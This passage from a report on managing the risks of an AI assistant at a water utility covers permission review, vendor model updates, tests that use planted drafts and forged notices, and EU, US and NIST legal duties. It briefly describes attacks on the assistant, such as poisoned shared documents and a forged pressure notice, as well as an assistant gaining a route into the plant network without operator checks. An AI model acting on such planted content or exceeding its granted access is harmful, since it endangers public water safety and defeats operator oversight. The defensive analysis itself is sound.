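| Engineers replace a pump, pipe or interlock | The possible harm, and what depends on what | The scores and the check for shared information |

A new permission deserves the fullest review, even if it looks like a small convenience. Suppose the vendor offers a button that sends an approved change straight to the plant. It would save the operator a few minutes of typing, but it would also give the assistant a route into the plant network and remove the operator as a second check.

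The vendor can update the model without touching anything on the utility's premises, so the utility may not hear about it. The contract should require notice, ideally with time to repeat the tests on the new version. A vendor with hundreds of customers may refuse to delay an update for one of them. In that case, the utility can run a small set of tests automatically every week and look into any sudden change in the model's answers.

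ATLAS grades a technique as "realised" whoever the victim was, so when the utility reads about an attack, it should check whether the technique could start one of its own attack paths. A single forged notice at another water company would matter a great deal.

Other changes happen gradually, such as staff coming to trust the assistant a little more each month. The team has the best chance of noticing them if it repeats the planted drafts at a yearly review and compares the results with the previous year's.

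### Legal duties

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

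Whether the rules would cover this assistant depends on its purpose. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and gives monitoring water pressure as an example. An assistant that only suggests cheaper pumping times may well not fit that description, but it probably would if the vendor sold it as a way to keep pipes within safe pressures. A utility that decided on its own to use a general assistant to keep pressures safe could take on the legal duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user.

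Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, protect it against attacks such as data poisoning, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. An operator that uses such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A multi-year contract signed today would still be running when these duties begin, so the utility should ask the vendor now who will supply the logs.

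General security law applies whether or not the AI counts as high-risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive, implemented through national laws, requires medium-sized and large drinking-water suppliers to manage cyber risks, including risks from their vendors. In the United States, a 2018 law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their electronic and automated systems and to review the assessment every five years. A vendor might update its model dozens of times in that period, so a utility could comply with the law while using a badly outdated threat model.

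Most AI-specific guidance is voluntary, including the joint principles from CISA and its partners. Those agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would fill part of this gap by adapting NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. The profile is meant to cover old equipment, resistance to deliberate manipulation, and systems that fail safely and lose performance gradually. One example is a diagnostic assistant that gives traceable reasons for its recommendations, which would help an engineer see that a pressure limit came from a single unverified notice. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026)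 lists water among the sectors the profile will address. So far NIST has published only the two-page plan, which contains nothing for an operator to comply with.

NIST is also revising its main guide to OT security. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in January NIST was considering new guidance on AI and machine learning in OT. NIST released a full public draft of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) in September, with comments due by 30 November. The draft has a longer introduction to OT sectors that now covers water and wastewater, but NIST's summary of the main changes doesn't mention AI.

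Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says regulators and plaintiffs could use another NIST draft, on AI and cybersecurity, as a benchmark for "reasonable" security. If the northern main burst, lawyers would ask what the utility knew about the assistant and when. A dated threat model would help the utility answer, but it could also hurt the utility's case if it identified the shared document library as a danger and nobody had acted on the warning.
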